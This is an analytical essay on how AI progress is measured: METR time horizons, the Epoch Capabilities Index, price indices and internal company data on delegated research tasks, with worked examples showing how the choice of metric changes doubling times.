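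Failures on very easy tasks cause a related problem. If a model sometimes makes careless mistakes on one-minute tasks, the fitted logistic curve becomes flatter, because a steep curve would put success there at almost 100%. A flatter curve drops below 80% at a shorter task length and tends to reach 50% at a longer one. In a March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that for recent models, reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Moss (2026) argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

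The growth rates of the two horizons are very similar, and METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. For anyone regulating a use in which errors are costly, the length of task a model can do with 99% reliability today matters more than the growth rate, and they can't work it out from a doubling time.

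### Are equal multiples equal steps?

The logistic formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that could bend to fit the data. They also estimated each task's difficulty from how well the models did on it.

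The resulting curve is nearly straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A typical 25-minute task in this suite is hardly more difficult for AI models than a typical 3-minute one, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are ten-fold increases.

To check that their curve wasn't just following noise, Nguyen and Fithian fitted it to some families of tasks and used it to predict results on the others. On all 12 measures, the new curve's central estimates were more accurate than those from a slightly improved version of METR's method. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. The correction therefore has little effect on recent horizons, but it affects the models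 at the start of a trend measured from 2023.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's underlying ability, a number without a unit. Once rescaled, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. This suggests METR's chart is a good record of steady gains in ability, even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate.

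A claim about doubling, though, needs the minutes. An ability score of this kind is on an interval scale, so a doubling is meaningful only after the score is converted into human time. Nguyen and Fithian question this conversion, and see no reason to assume that it will stay roughly straight for tasks longer than the 30 hours or so that the data covered. If there is another flat region at, say, 50 to 200 hours, horizons could double quickly there with little improvement in the models. In a steep region, the same improvement would produce a much longer doubling time.

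### Why the slope is steadier than the level

In late November 2026, ErnestScribbler published *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* on LessWrong. METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, even when it comes from a few attempts or an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

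Systematic errors had larger effects. If METR's contractors were all faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals typically differ from each other, the horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because leaving out people who struggle, like the person in the earlier example who gave up after six hours, makes tasks look shorter than they are. Using contractors who don't know the project makes tasks look longer, and nobody has established which effect is larger.

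Yet in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The reason is visible in the equation of the trend line. If H is the horizon at time t and T is the doubling time, then

log2(H) = a + t/T

Multiplying every horizon by 2.3 adds log2(2.3), or about 1.2, to the constant a, which moves the whole line up without changing T. In the invented example, doubling all the human times would turn horizons of 30 minutes and four hours into one hour and eight hours, which is still an eight-fold increase in a year. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) makes a similar point about the choice of curve, saying that many shapes other than the logistic fit the success rates reasonably well and still give an exponential trend.

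An error in the level still matters when forecasting the date models will reach a particular horizon. At a doubling time of 131 days, 1.2 doublings take about five months, so a forecast of June could be five months too early or too late even if the trend line has exactly the right slope.

### Errors that could tilt the trend

An error that affects long tasks more than short ones changes the slope, because newer models have longer horizons. ErnestScribbler suggests that the harder tasks may have gone to stronger professionals, but couldn't test this without more data from METR. If they did, the people who did the easier tasks would have taken longer on the harder ones, and METR would be underestimating the horizons of recent models. In the invented example, suppose the people who did the four-hour tasks were unusually good, and the people who did the 30-minute tasks would have needed six hours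 for them. Model B's horizon becomes six hours, the growth over the year becomes 12-fold, and the doubling time falls from 4 months to 3.3.

Wrong guesses about how long tasks take could make the doubling time look too short or too long. If experts overestimated the times for long tasks by 50%, model B's true horizon would be 2 hours 40 minutes and the doubling time would be 5 months. Such an error would be hard to detect because TH1.1 has measured times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks.

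One can roughly estimate the effect on METR's own trend. From the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon on TH1.1 doubled about six and a half times. If the newest horizons were too low by a factor of two and the oldest were right, there would have been seven and a half doublings, and the doubling time would drop from 131 days to about 113. If the newest horizons were too high by a factor of two, it would rise to about 155 days. Both results are inside METR's confidence interval of 107 to 161 days.

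METR has already corrected one small error of this kind, a mistake in regularization, which keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. METR reports that the correction, made in March 2026, lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. A 20% drop is about a third of a doubling, so over six and a half doublings it would lengthen the doubling time by about 5%, or a week. The alternative curves that lower recent horizons by up to 35% would lengthen it by about 10%, or two weeks, if they left the older models unchanged.

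## Can a benchmark score double?

Few benchmarks record how long each task takes humans, as METR's does. Most report only the percentage of tasks that a model gets right, and a percentage can't keep doubling. A score that doubles from 45% to 90% can't double again, because the maximum is 100%. The model can still improve, but the improvement has to be measured in some other quantity, and the choice of quantity affects how fast the model appears to improve.

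### One set of results, three doubling times

Here are invented results for the best model on one benchmark over three years. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of success.

| Date | Score | Error rate | Odds of success | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45% | 55% | 0.82 | −0.2 |
| After 1 year | 90% | 10% | 9 | 2.2 |
| After 2 years | 95% | 5% | 19 | 2.9 |
| After 3 years | 99% | 1% | 99 | 4.6 |

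In the first year the score doubles, so its doubling time is 12 months. The error rate falls by a factor of 5.5, or halves every 4.9 months. The odds of success grow 11-fold, or double every 3.5 months. All three figures correctly describe the same test results.

Whether progress appears to be slowing also depends on whether we measure the score or the error rate. The score gains 45 percentage points in the first year, 5 in the second and 4 in the third, so progress appears to nearly stop. But the error rate takes 12 months to halve in the second year and only 5.2 months in the third, so by that measure progress becomes more than twice as fast. The error rate is probably more useful to a user who has to find and fix every mistake.

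Even zero can be a misleading baseline for a percentage score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) points out that random guessing earns 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options. On such a test, going from 45% to 90% doubles the score but more than triples the margin above guessing, from 20 points to 65. Mistakes in a benchmark can also lower its ceiling. If 4% of the official answers are wrong, a flawless model scores 96%, and a model with 95% is one point from the maximum instead of five.

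Epoch AI reports that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. By then the best models all score near the top, and the benchmark can no longer show which is better. Measuring progress over longer periods therefore requires linking old tests to new ones.

### How item-response models join different tests

Educational researchers had a similar problem with students who sat different exams. Their solution, item response theory, estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. Epoch AI uses this formula for AI models:

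ln(s / (1 − s)) = α × (C − D)

Here s is the model's expected score, C is its capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When C and D are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α sets how quickly the score changes as capability moves away from that point. METR's logistic curve has the same shape, but METR measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, while here the software infers difficulty from the scores.

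Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on the old benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on the old benchmark (log-odds of 2) and 50% on the new one. Model B is therefore 2 units more capable than model A, and the new benchmark is 2 units harder than the old one. Model C takes only the new benchmark and scores 88%, which puts it 2 units above model B and 4 above model A. Models A and C can be compared, even though they share no benchmark, because model B took both.

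Real benchmarks have different slopes, which the software must also estimate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark with a slope of 0.08, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on Epoch AI's scale. To go from an expected score of 20% to one of 80%, a model has to gain about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. According to *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, a steep benchmark is very sensitive but only within a narrow range of capability, while a shallow one covers a wider range.

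### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to many benchmarks at once. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind first fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. By mid-2026 the index covered 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't force scores to rise steadily over time.

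Benchmark results don't determine the scale's zero or its unit, so someone has to choose both. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the gaps between them, so the expected scores stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the expected scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues put the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. On their scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The public index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

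On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI announced a switch to a Bayesian method. The original method searched for the single set of numbers that best matched the observed scores. A Bayesian method starts with a broad range of possible values and uses the scores to narrow it, producing a range of plausible capabilities for each model. Epoch AI reports the average of that range and a 90% interval. The new method also allows some benchmarks to have noisier results than others. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet define the scale, so they have no intervals, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

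Scores could shift even before the change of method, because Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results come in. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gave Gemini 3 Pro 153.99, while the September 2026 data gave it 153.06. At the current pace, that difference amounts to more than three weeks of progress.

### Fourteen points a year

Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI got this figure by fitting a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release, from o1-mini at 136.6 to Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 in June 2026. A separate line for non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by only 6 points a year.

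In mid-September 2026, before the change of method, GPT-6 Astra held the record at 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and four above GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The line fitted to the earlier models passes through 165.8 at that date, so GPT-6 Astra was almost exactly on trend. That was not a very demanding test of the trend, since the 90% prediction interval ran from about 162 to 171.

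The doubling time implied by a trend of 14 points a year depends on where the scale's zero is, even though the models and their progress are the same. Starting from GPT-5's 150, a doubling to 300 would take 10.7 years. On the original scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and the same trend is 0.59 units a year, so a doubling would take 4.5 years. If Epoch AI had set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0 and GPT-5 at 20, doubling GPT-5's score would take 17 months.

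Even with an agreed zero, steady growth on this index would give longer and longer doubling times, which someone could mistake for a slowdown. A score that grows by 14 points a year takes one year to go from 14 to 28, two more to reach 56 and four more to reach 112.

### Converting points into hours

Ho and colleagues convert capability into METR's time horizon, which does have a true zero. They took models with both measurements, fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of them, and checked it on the rest. With the horizon in minutes, the result is

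time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The time horizon doubles with each increase of ln 2 / 3.69, or 0.19 units, which is about 4.5 points on the public index. Epoch AI gives a similar figure of roughly 5 points per doubling at the time of the index's launch. If the index rises 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 3.8 to 4.3 months. Ho and colleagues measured growth of 0.55 units a year. They convert this to a doubling time of about five months in their main text and four in a footnote, while their formula gives 4.1 months.

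This agrees well with METR's doubling times since 2023, but it is not independent evidence for them. The conversion formula comes from METR's horizons, so any error in METR's human times would also affect the result.

The fit explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. The 85% figure can overstate how precisely the score predicts the horizon, because newer models tend to do better on both measures, and two quantities that rise together over time will correlate strongly even if they are only loosely related. Individual models can have horizons far from what the fit predicts. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both score 150 in the September 2026 data, yet METR's horizon for Opus 4.5 is 1.5 to 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's, depending on the version of METR's task suite.

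The conversion has held up reasonably well for newer models. GPT-6 Astra scored 16 points more than GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. At 5 points per doubling, that multiplies the horizon by about nine. On METR's second task suite, this predicts a horizon of about 32 hours starting from GPT-5, or 49 hours starting from Opus 4.5. In November, using a newer suite, METR estimated the horizon of such models at about 40 hours, or one working week.

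Extrapolating the formula requires assuming that the line stays straight for longer tasks and that 5 points will keep the same meaning after Epoch AI adds benchmarks or changes its method. Epoch AI limits the 5-point figure to the time of launch.

### The case against any capability axis

A more basic objection is that AI capability has no good vertical axis, and that the ECI's points aren't equal steps of anything people care about. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but they can show how much better only if a point stands for the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale.

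Test designers can easily break this condition without meaning to. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a designer may have packed a benchmark with tasks of about the same difficulty, and argues that a 10-point gain early on may then reflect a very different amount of real progress than a 10-point gain later.

Item-response models are meant to correct for this, but they depend on an assumed curve shape. On the ECI's logistic curve, going from 99% to 99.9% takes 2.3 times as large a gain in capability as going from 50% to 73%. On a curve based on the normal distribution, which statisticians also use for test results, the ratio is only 1.25. The two curves look almost the same over most of their length, so benchmark results may not show which is right. Without the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, the scores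 establish little more than the order of the models.

Benchmarks also change along with the models. Designers want tests that are hard but not impossible for today's best models, and they write new ones when the old ones saturate. More than half of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used came out in 2024 or 2025. Many of the older ones test common sense, reading or general knowledge, while the newer ones include difficult mathematics, programming and computer use. If developers train models for the skills that new benchmarks test, "general capability" increasingly means what the newest models do best, and their scores rise faster.

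Even a perfect scale of the ability to answer benchmark questions would not measure usefulness or danger. A small gain could matter a great deal if it made a model reliable enough to work without supervision. If the model was already good enough for the job, even a large gain could matter little.

Converting to time horizons doesn't avoid the problem. The horizon rose from 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a gain of about 400 minutes. If minutes were equal steps of capability, that one update would be a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined, yet it raised the ECI score by 5 points. Hours are a proper unit for task length, but it doesn't follow that they are one for capability.

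The Y-axis essay favors tracking important milestones, comparing sample outputs side by side, or looking at economic data such as how widely people use AI. It acknowledges that economic data is slower to arrive and harder to collect.

### Can an index without a zero show acceleration?

Epoch AI accepts part of the objection. According to its guide to the index, neither a score nor a slope means anything by itself, but a change in slope shows that progress has sped up or slowed down. Similarly, saying that a room is warming twice as fast requires degrees of equal size but not a true zero. It matters a lot whether this reasoning holds for the ECI. For example, Globaia reports that METR used Anthropic's own version of the index in its November 2026 assessment of research acceleration at the company.

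Several analyses have found that growth accelerated. Ho and colleagues found that it rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024, an acceleration of 1.95 times. Epoch AI later found a 90% acceleration at the same date and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon from October 2024. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested four measures of capability by checking how well different curves predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures.

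The earlier test was prone to false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran it on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. They had also set a doubling in speed as the threshold, and the real data narrowly missed it. They recommend using the test to prompt further investigation. The 2026 report provides better evidence than this test does.

A change in the tests could still explain some of the increase. Reasoning models arrived at around the same time as newer, harder benchmarks, so a shift in what the ECI measures could look like faster progress. METR's results are only partly reassuring, because its suite also combines very short software tasks with longer ones that have many steps. The reply to the objection therefore works only if the spacing of the scale stays the same from one period to the next, which can be tested.

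### Perfect scores

One test is whether small technical choices move the index. The Bayesian method can't use a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes these to 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results.

The formula shows why the cut-off can matter. A score of 99.9% has log-odds of 6.9, and a score of 99% has log-odds of 4.6. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, those scores alone would place a model 33 and 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, respectively. The model's other results bring its estimate closer to a plausible value, so its final score should differ by much less than 11 points. The choice of cut-off would have made little difference under the original method, which compared percentages directly, because 99% and 99.9% are less than one percentage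 point apart.

New models are the most likely to get perfect scores on older tests, so the cut-off may have the most effect on the recent end of the trend, where people look for signs of acceleration.

### What happens without the suspect benchmarks

A study of AI prices tests spacing more thoroughly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures how fast the price of a given level of capability fell between January 2025 and July 2026. It links 21,024 posted prices for AI models to a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores.

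Simply following each model's own price shows a fall of only 0.07 a year in the logarithm of the price, or 7%. This misses most of the improvement, because developers tend to release better models at similar prices instead of cutting the prices of old ones. Zhu therefore fitted this equation to prices in a moving 13-month window:

ln(price) = constant + β × capability + month effect

The month effects measure how the price of a fixed level of capability changes over time, and β measures how much more expensive a more capable model is. Under Zhu's preregistered method, the logarithm of the price fell by 0.51 a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), which means the price fell about 40% a year, or halved every 16 months. This is much slower than the 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of a fixed level of performance, partly because Zhu averages over all the models on sale rather than following only the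 cheapest.

Zhu's scale relies on ten benchmarks to link older models to newer ones. In tests on nine of them, six gave different results for models from different release years even after allowing for the models' overall capability. One possible reason is contamination, which happens when test questions get into a model's training data and inflate its score. Zhu then rebuilt the scale without those six. The models stayed in almost exactly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.998 (1 would be perfect agreement), but the measured fall in prices slowed:

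| How Zhu treated errors in capability | Yearly fall in log price, all ten | Without the six | Halving time, all ten | Without the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered method (random draws of capability) | 0.51 | 0.34 | 16 months | 24 months |
| Statistical correction | 0.75 | 0.35 | 11 months | 24 months |
| No allowance for errors | 0.89 | 0.38 | 9 months | 22 months |

Removing the benchmarks lowered the yearly rate by 0.40 with the statistical correction and by 0.51 with no allowance for errors, and both intervals exclude zero. With the registered method the drop was 0.17, but its interval runs from −0.32 to 0.67, so the effect is uncertain. Zhu says the data cannot show which treatment is right.

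The average capability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations with or without the six benchmarks. Removing the six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the spacing between them, and with it the extra price of a more capable one. With all ten benchmarks and no allowance for errors, β roughly halved over the period, from 1.24 to 0.63. On the scale built without the six, it nearly doubled, from 0.27 to 0.49.

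Zhu also had to move perfect scores slightly inward, but the size of that adjustment mattered much less. Halving it changed the yearly rate only from 0.50 to 0.49. The period covered had a larger effect. Two months, February and September 2025, account for half of the total fall in the registered index, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. An earlier version of the paper gave a rate of 0.73 because it included August 2026, when the prices came from a different source.

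The ECI's acceleration could still be real despite these results. Zhu studied prices, and the steady rise in average capability is somewhat reassuring for anyone who uses an index to track overall progress. But Zhu's scale draws on Epoch AI's benchmark data and correlates at 0.93 with the ECI, so the ECI could have similar problems with spacing. A high rank correlation between two versions of the index can't rule these out. Refitting the ECI without the suspect benchmarks would be more informative, because it would show whether the slope still changes in 2024 and by how much.

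## How much does the answer change with the kind of work and the choices made in measuring it?

Most of the trends described so far come from software, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. Legislators who write rules for hospitals, banks or laboratories also need to know how fast AI is improving at the work people do there. Kinds of work can differ in the length of task that AI models can already do (the level) and in how quickly that length doubles (the speed).

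### Why a gap in level is a delay

Suppose that AI models can do 32-hour tasks in software but only one-hour tasks in accounting, and that task length doubles every four months in both. Accounting is five doublings behind, so it always reaches a given task length 20 months after software does. If task length in accounting instead doubles every eight months, it takes 40 months to reach 32 hours. By then, task length in software has doubled ten more times, and the ratio between the two has grown from 32 to 1,024.

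METR looked at other domains in 2025 and found large differences in their time horizons. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons grew at broadly similar speeds across nine benchmark domains. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A thousand-fold range is about ten doublings, so at four months per doubling, some kinds of work would reach a given horizon more than three years after others.

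A benchmark needs tasks with clear criteria for success, so even nine domains leave out much of what people do at work. Physical work seems to be particularly far behind. Margondai and colleagues cite a finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. That is the success rate at one date, so we can't infer from it how fast robots are improving.

### A horizon without human timings

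Paying professionals to attempt long tasks is expensive, which is one reason few organisations have copied METR's method. *WeirdML Time Horizons* replaced the timings with guesses by AI models. WeirdML is a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning problems, such as recognising a shape from scattered points. Its creator asked four AI models how long a typical AI researcher, working without AI help, would need to reach each of five scores, from 25% to 95%, on each problem. The guesses sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

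The creator then fitted a logistic curve to the results of each of ten models that had set a record on the benchmark. The 50% horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months (95% interval: 3.8 to 5.8).

Time horizons on WeirdML grow at close to the rate METR found, but they are much longer. GPT-5's horizon is 14.5 hours on WeirdML, about six times its 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's tasks. METR let people use AI on some of its tasks, which shortens the human times and may partly explain the gap. The AI models' guesses of how long people would take on WeirdML may also be too high. Before seeing those guesses, WeirdML's creator estimated the times for three of the problems. The creator's estimates were a third as long as the models' for the easiest score and an eighth as long for the hardest.

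Correcting all the guesses to match lowered the horizons by a factor of three to eight and lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months (4.4 to 6.8). The doubling time lengthened because the correction was larger for longer tasks. The uncorrected horizons grew 94-fold in 32 months. If the first horizon is three times too high and the last is eight times too high, the true growth is 35-fold and the doubling time is 6.2 months. The corrected horizons agree well with METR's, though the creator thinks this is probably a coincidence.

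WeirdML also allows a test of whether tasks that take people equally long are equally hard for AI. When its creator fitted separate curves for GPT-5, the model's horizon was shorter for the highest scores than for the lowest. This may be because some tasks need a clever idea and little code, while others need a lot of routine code and no special insight. Both kinds might take a person a day, but AI has a much bigger advantage on the routine kind. The level of the horizon therefore depends on the kind of work, even within one benchmark.

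WeirdML is also the only one of Epoch AI's four capability measures in which it did not find acceleration. The other three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and developers have deliberately used reinforcement learning to improve their models. WeirdML gives models no external tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the first reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in speed. The acceleration may be real in the fields that developers have targeted and weaker or absent elsewhere.

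### Research tasks that OpenAI delegates

Benchmarks give every model the same tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead looked at the work that the company's own researchers hand to AI agents, and estimated how often the agents finish it without human help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports these success rates:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
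|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula can turn these four numbers into rough time horizons if we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale. In March, the odds of success halved when task length doubled, from 0.30 for the shorter tasks to 0.15 for the longer ones. In October, they fell by a factor of only 1.6, from 0.85 to 0.54.

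On these curves, the 50% horizon rises from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes in seven months, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes, a rate that would double it every 19 months. The rates differ because the agents improved more on the longer tasks, which made the curve flatter.

Both figures are imprecise, especially the 80% horizon, because it relies on the curve continuing down to tasks ten times shorter than any in the table. Still, the results suggest that although METR's 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, those for real work may not.

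The tasks also changed between March and October. As The Rundown AI points out, stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If a team at first delegated only writing serving code, then switched 40% of its delegated tasks to monitoring, its success rate would rise from 25% to 47% with no change in the agents.

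Other figures from inside the companies grow much faster, but they measure different things. The daily running time of OpenAI's agents grew eleven-fold, to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher, which shows how much researchers use the agents but not the quality of their output. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. Claude's share doubled in less than six weeks on average, mainly because it started near zero, and it can double only once more because it can't exceed 100%.

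### Work that needs judgement

A program can check whether code runs, but not whether a research question is worth asking. In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues at METR therefore included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI capabilities. METR's researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

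Models have improved on these tasks too. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But grades like these only rank models, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. A pass mark like this can show that models are still below a useful level, but not how quickly they are approaching it. Even models that improve steadily will fail until they reach the mark, so people who look only at whether models pass might think nothing had changed.

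### Naam's case against the horizon chart

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that data from inside AI companies contradict METR's chart and the forecasts that extend it. He compares two horizons at 80% success. The internal horizon comes from OpenAI's delegated tasks and similar data that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The other is an estimate of what METR would measure, converted from the same models' ECI scores. The converted horizon is 33 times as long as the internal one for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, are more than 110 times as long as the internal ones.

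Naam gets a converted horizon of 26.7 hours when he instead uses the best model available on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times the figure for OpenAI, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes, and 177 times the figure for Google, which implies about 9 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. His explanation is that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can mark, while real work is messy.

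METR's original study found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. In its later work, agents scored substantially lower when METR judged the result as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

#### The choice of tasks

One objection to the internal data is that OpenAI's staff choose what to delegate. If they give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate can stay flat while the agents get much better, and the data would understate the speed of progress. But staff may also keep back work they expect an agent to fail at, in which case the horizon for all of OpenAI's research is even shorter than Naam's figure. To separate these effects, OpenAI could give old and new models the same sample of past tasks.

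#### Impossible tasks

Some delegated tasks may be impossible for anyone, for example because the instructions leave out necessary information or the experiment can't work. If 20% of tasks are impossible, a perfect agent scores 80%, and no real agent has an 80% horizon. The table below shows the 80% horizons recalculated from OpenAI's figures after removing an assumed share of impossible tasks from both groups in both months.

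| Share assumed impossible | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |

These shares are invented, but their effect on speed is large. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon doubles about as fast as METR's long-run trend. The level would also rise, from 16 to 44 minutes, but that would only narrow the gap from 33-fold to about 12-fold.

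#### The conversion from the ECI

The other side of Naam's comparison is uncertain too, because the conversion extends a line fitted mostly to shorter horizons. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis in which horizons at 80% success are about a quarter as long as those at 50%. For GPT-5, the ratio is closer to a fifth or a sixth. A horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% would therefore be roughly 110 to 150 hours at 50%, or around three working weeks. On METR's newest task suite, recent models have horizons of about one week.

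If we start from METR's one week, the 80% horizon is about 7 to 10 hours. That is still 36 to 50 times the 12 minutes for OpenAI's delegated tasks. The conversion can explain much of the 133-fold gap, but not all of it.

#### Anthropic's missing data

Naam also considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead. He uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not published the same kind of detail. A lead big enough to explain the gap seems unlikely for the public models, since Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are the top two models on the ECI. Anthropic's unreleased models could be further ahead.

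Naam makes a strong case that AI capability is lower on real work than on benchmarks, but a much weaker one that it grows more slowly. Each correction above still leaves a gap of more than ten-fold, while the slower growth is based on a few months of data and could largely disappear if some tasks are impossible. If capability grows equally fast on both, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about five doublings, or 22 months at METR's rate since 2023, and rules for real work could follow the benchmark trend with that delay. If the growth rates differ as much as the uncorrected 80% figures suggest, the gap grows more than four-fold every year, and no fixed delay would be right.

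### The measures side by side

Comparisons of doubling times often mix different quantities. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares several doubling times with Moore's law. It reports that the training compute of frontier models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024, and that the difficulty of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. It also reports that the smallest model able to solve a given difficult problem halves in size every three months. At that rate, the model would be 256 times smaller after two years, which would be a large gain in efficiency but would not necessarily extend what the best models can do.

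The table compares some of these measures. The last column shows the growth that each doubling time would produce over 24 months. It is included for comparison and is not a forecast.

| Quantity | Period | Doubling time | Growth over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of METR's software tasks, 50% success | 2019 to 2025 | 6.4 months | 13-fold |
| Length of METR's software tasks, 50% success | since 2023 | 4.3 months | 48-fold |
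| Length of text-based job tasks, fixed success rate | second quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | 3.8 months | 80-fold |
| Length of WeirdML tasks, 50% success | June 2023 to February 2026 | 4.8 months | 32-fold |
| Length of OpenAI's delegated tasks, 50% success | March to October 2026 | about 5 months | 28-fold |
| Length of OpenAI's delegated tasks, 80% success | March to October 2026 | about 19 months | 2.4-fold |
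| Training compute of frontier models | 2010 to 2024 | 5 to 6 months | 16-fold to 28-fold |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | since September 2024 | none | gain of 28 points |

At 50% success, recent estimates of the doubling time for task length range from about four to five months, even though they come from very different kinds of work. This is the best evidence that the pace is not peculiar to METR's tasks. It is weaker evidence than four independent measurements would be, because two of the estimates use guessed human times or a changing mix of tasks. Small differences in doubling time also compound, so over two years task length grows almost three times as much on the text-based tasks as on OpenAI's delegated tasks.

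Changing the success level has a much larger effect than changing the kind of work. In the OpenAI data, raising the success level from 50% to 80% reduces growth over two years from 28-fold to 2.4-fold.

O'Neill and colleagues treat their seven-month doubling time, which is for 80% success on METR's tasks, as a measure of capability in general. They write that AI systems are becoming more than three times as capable each year and will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. The 19-month doubling time for OpenAI's delegated tasks, also for 80% success, gives about 14-fold growth over six years. O'Neill and colleagues do, however, warn that the exponential trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

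### When the metric decides who is catching up

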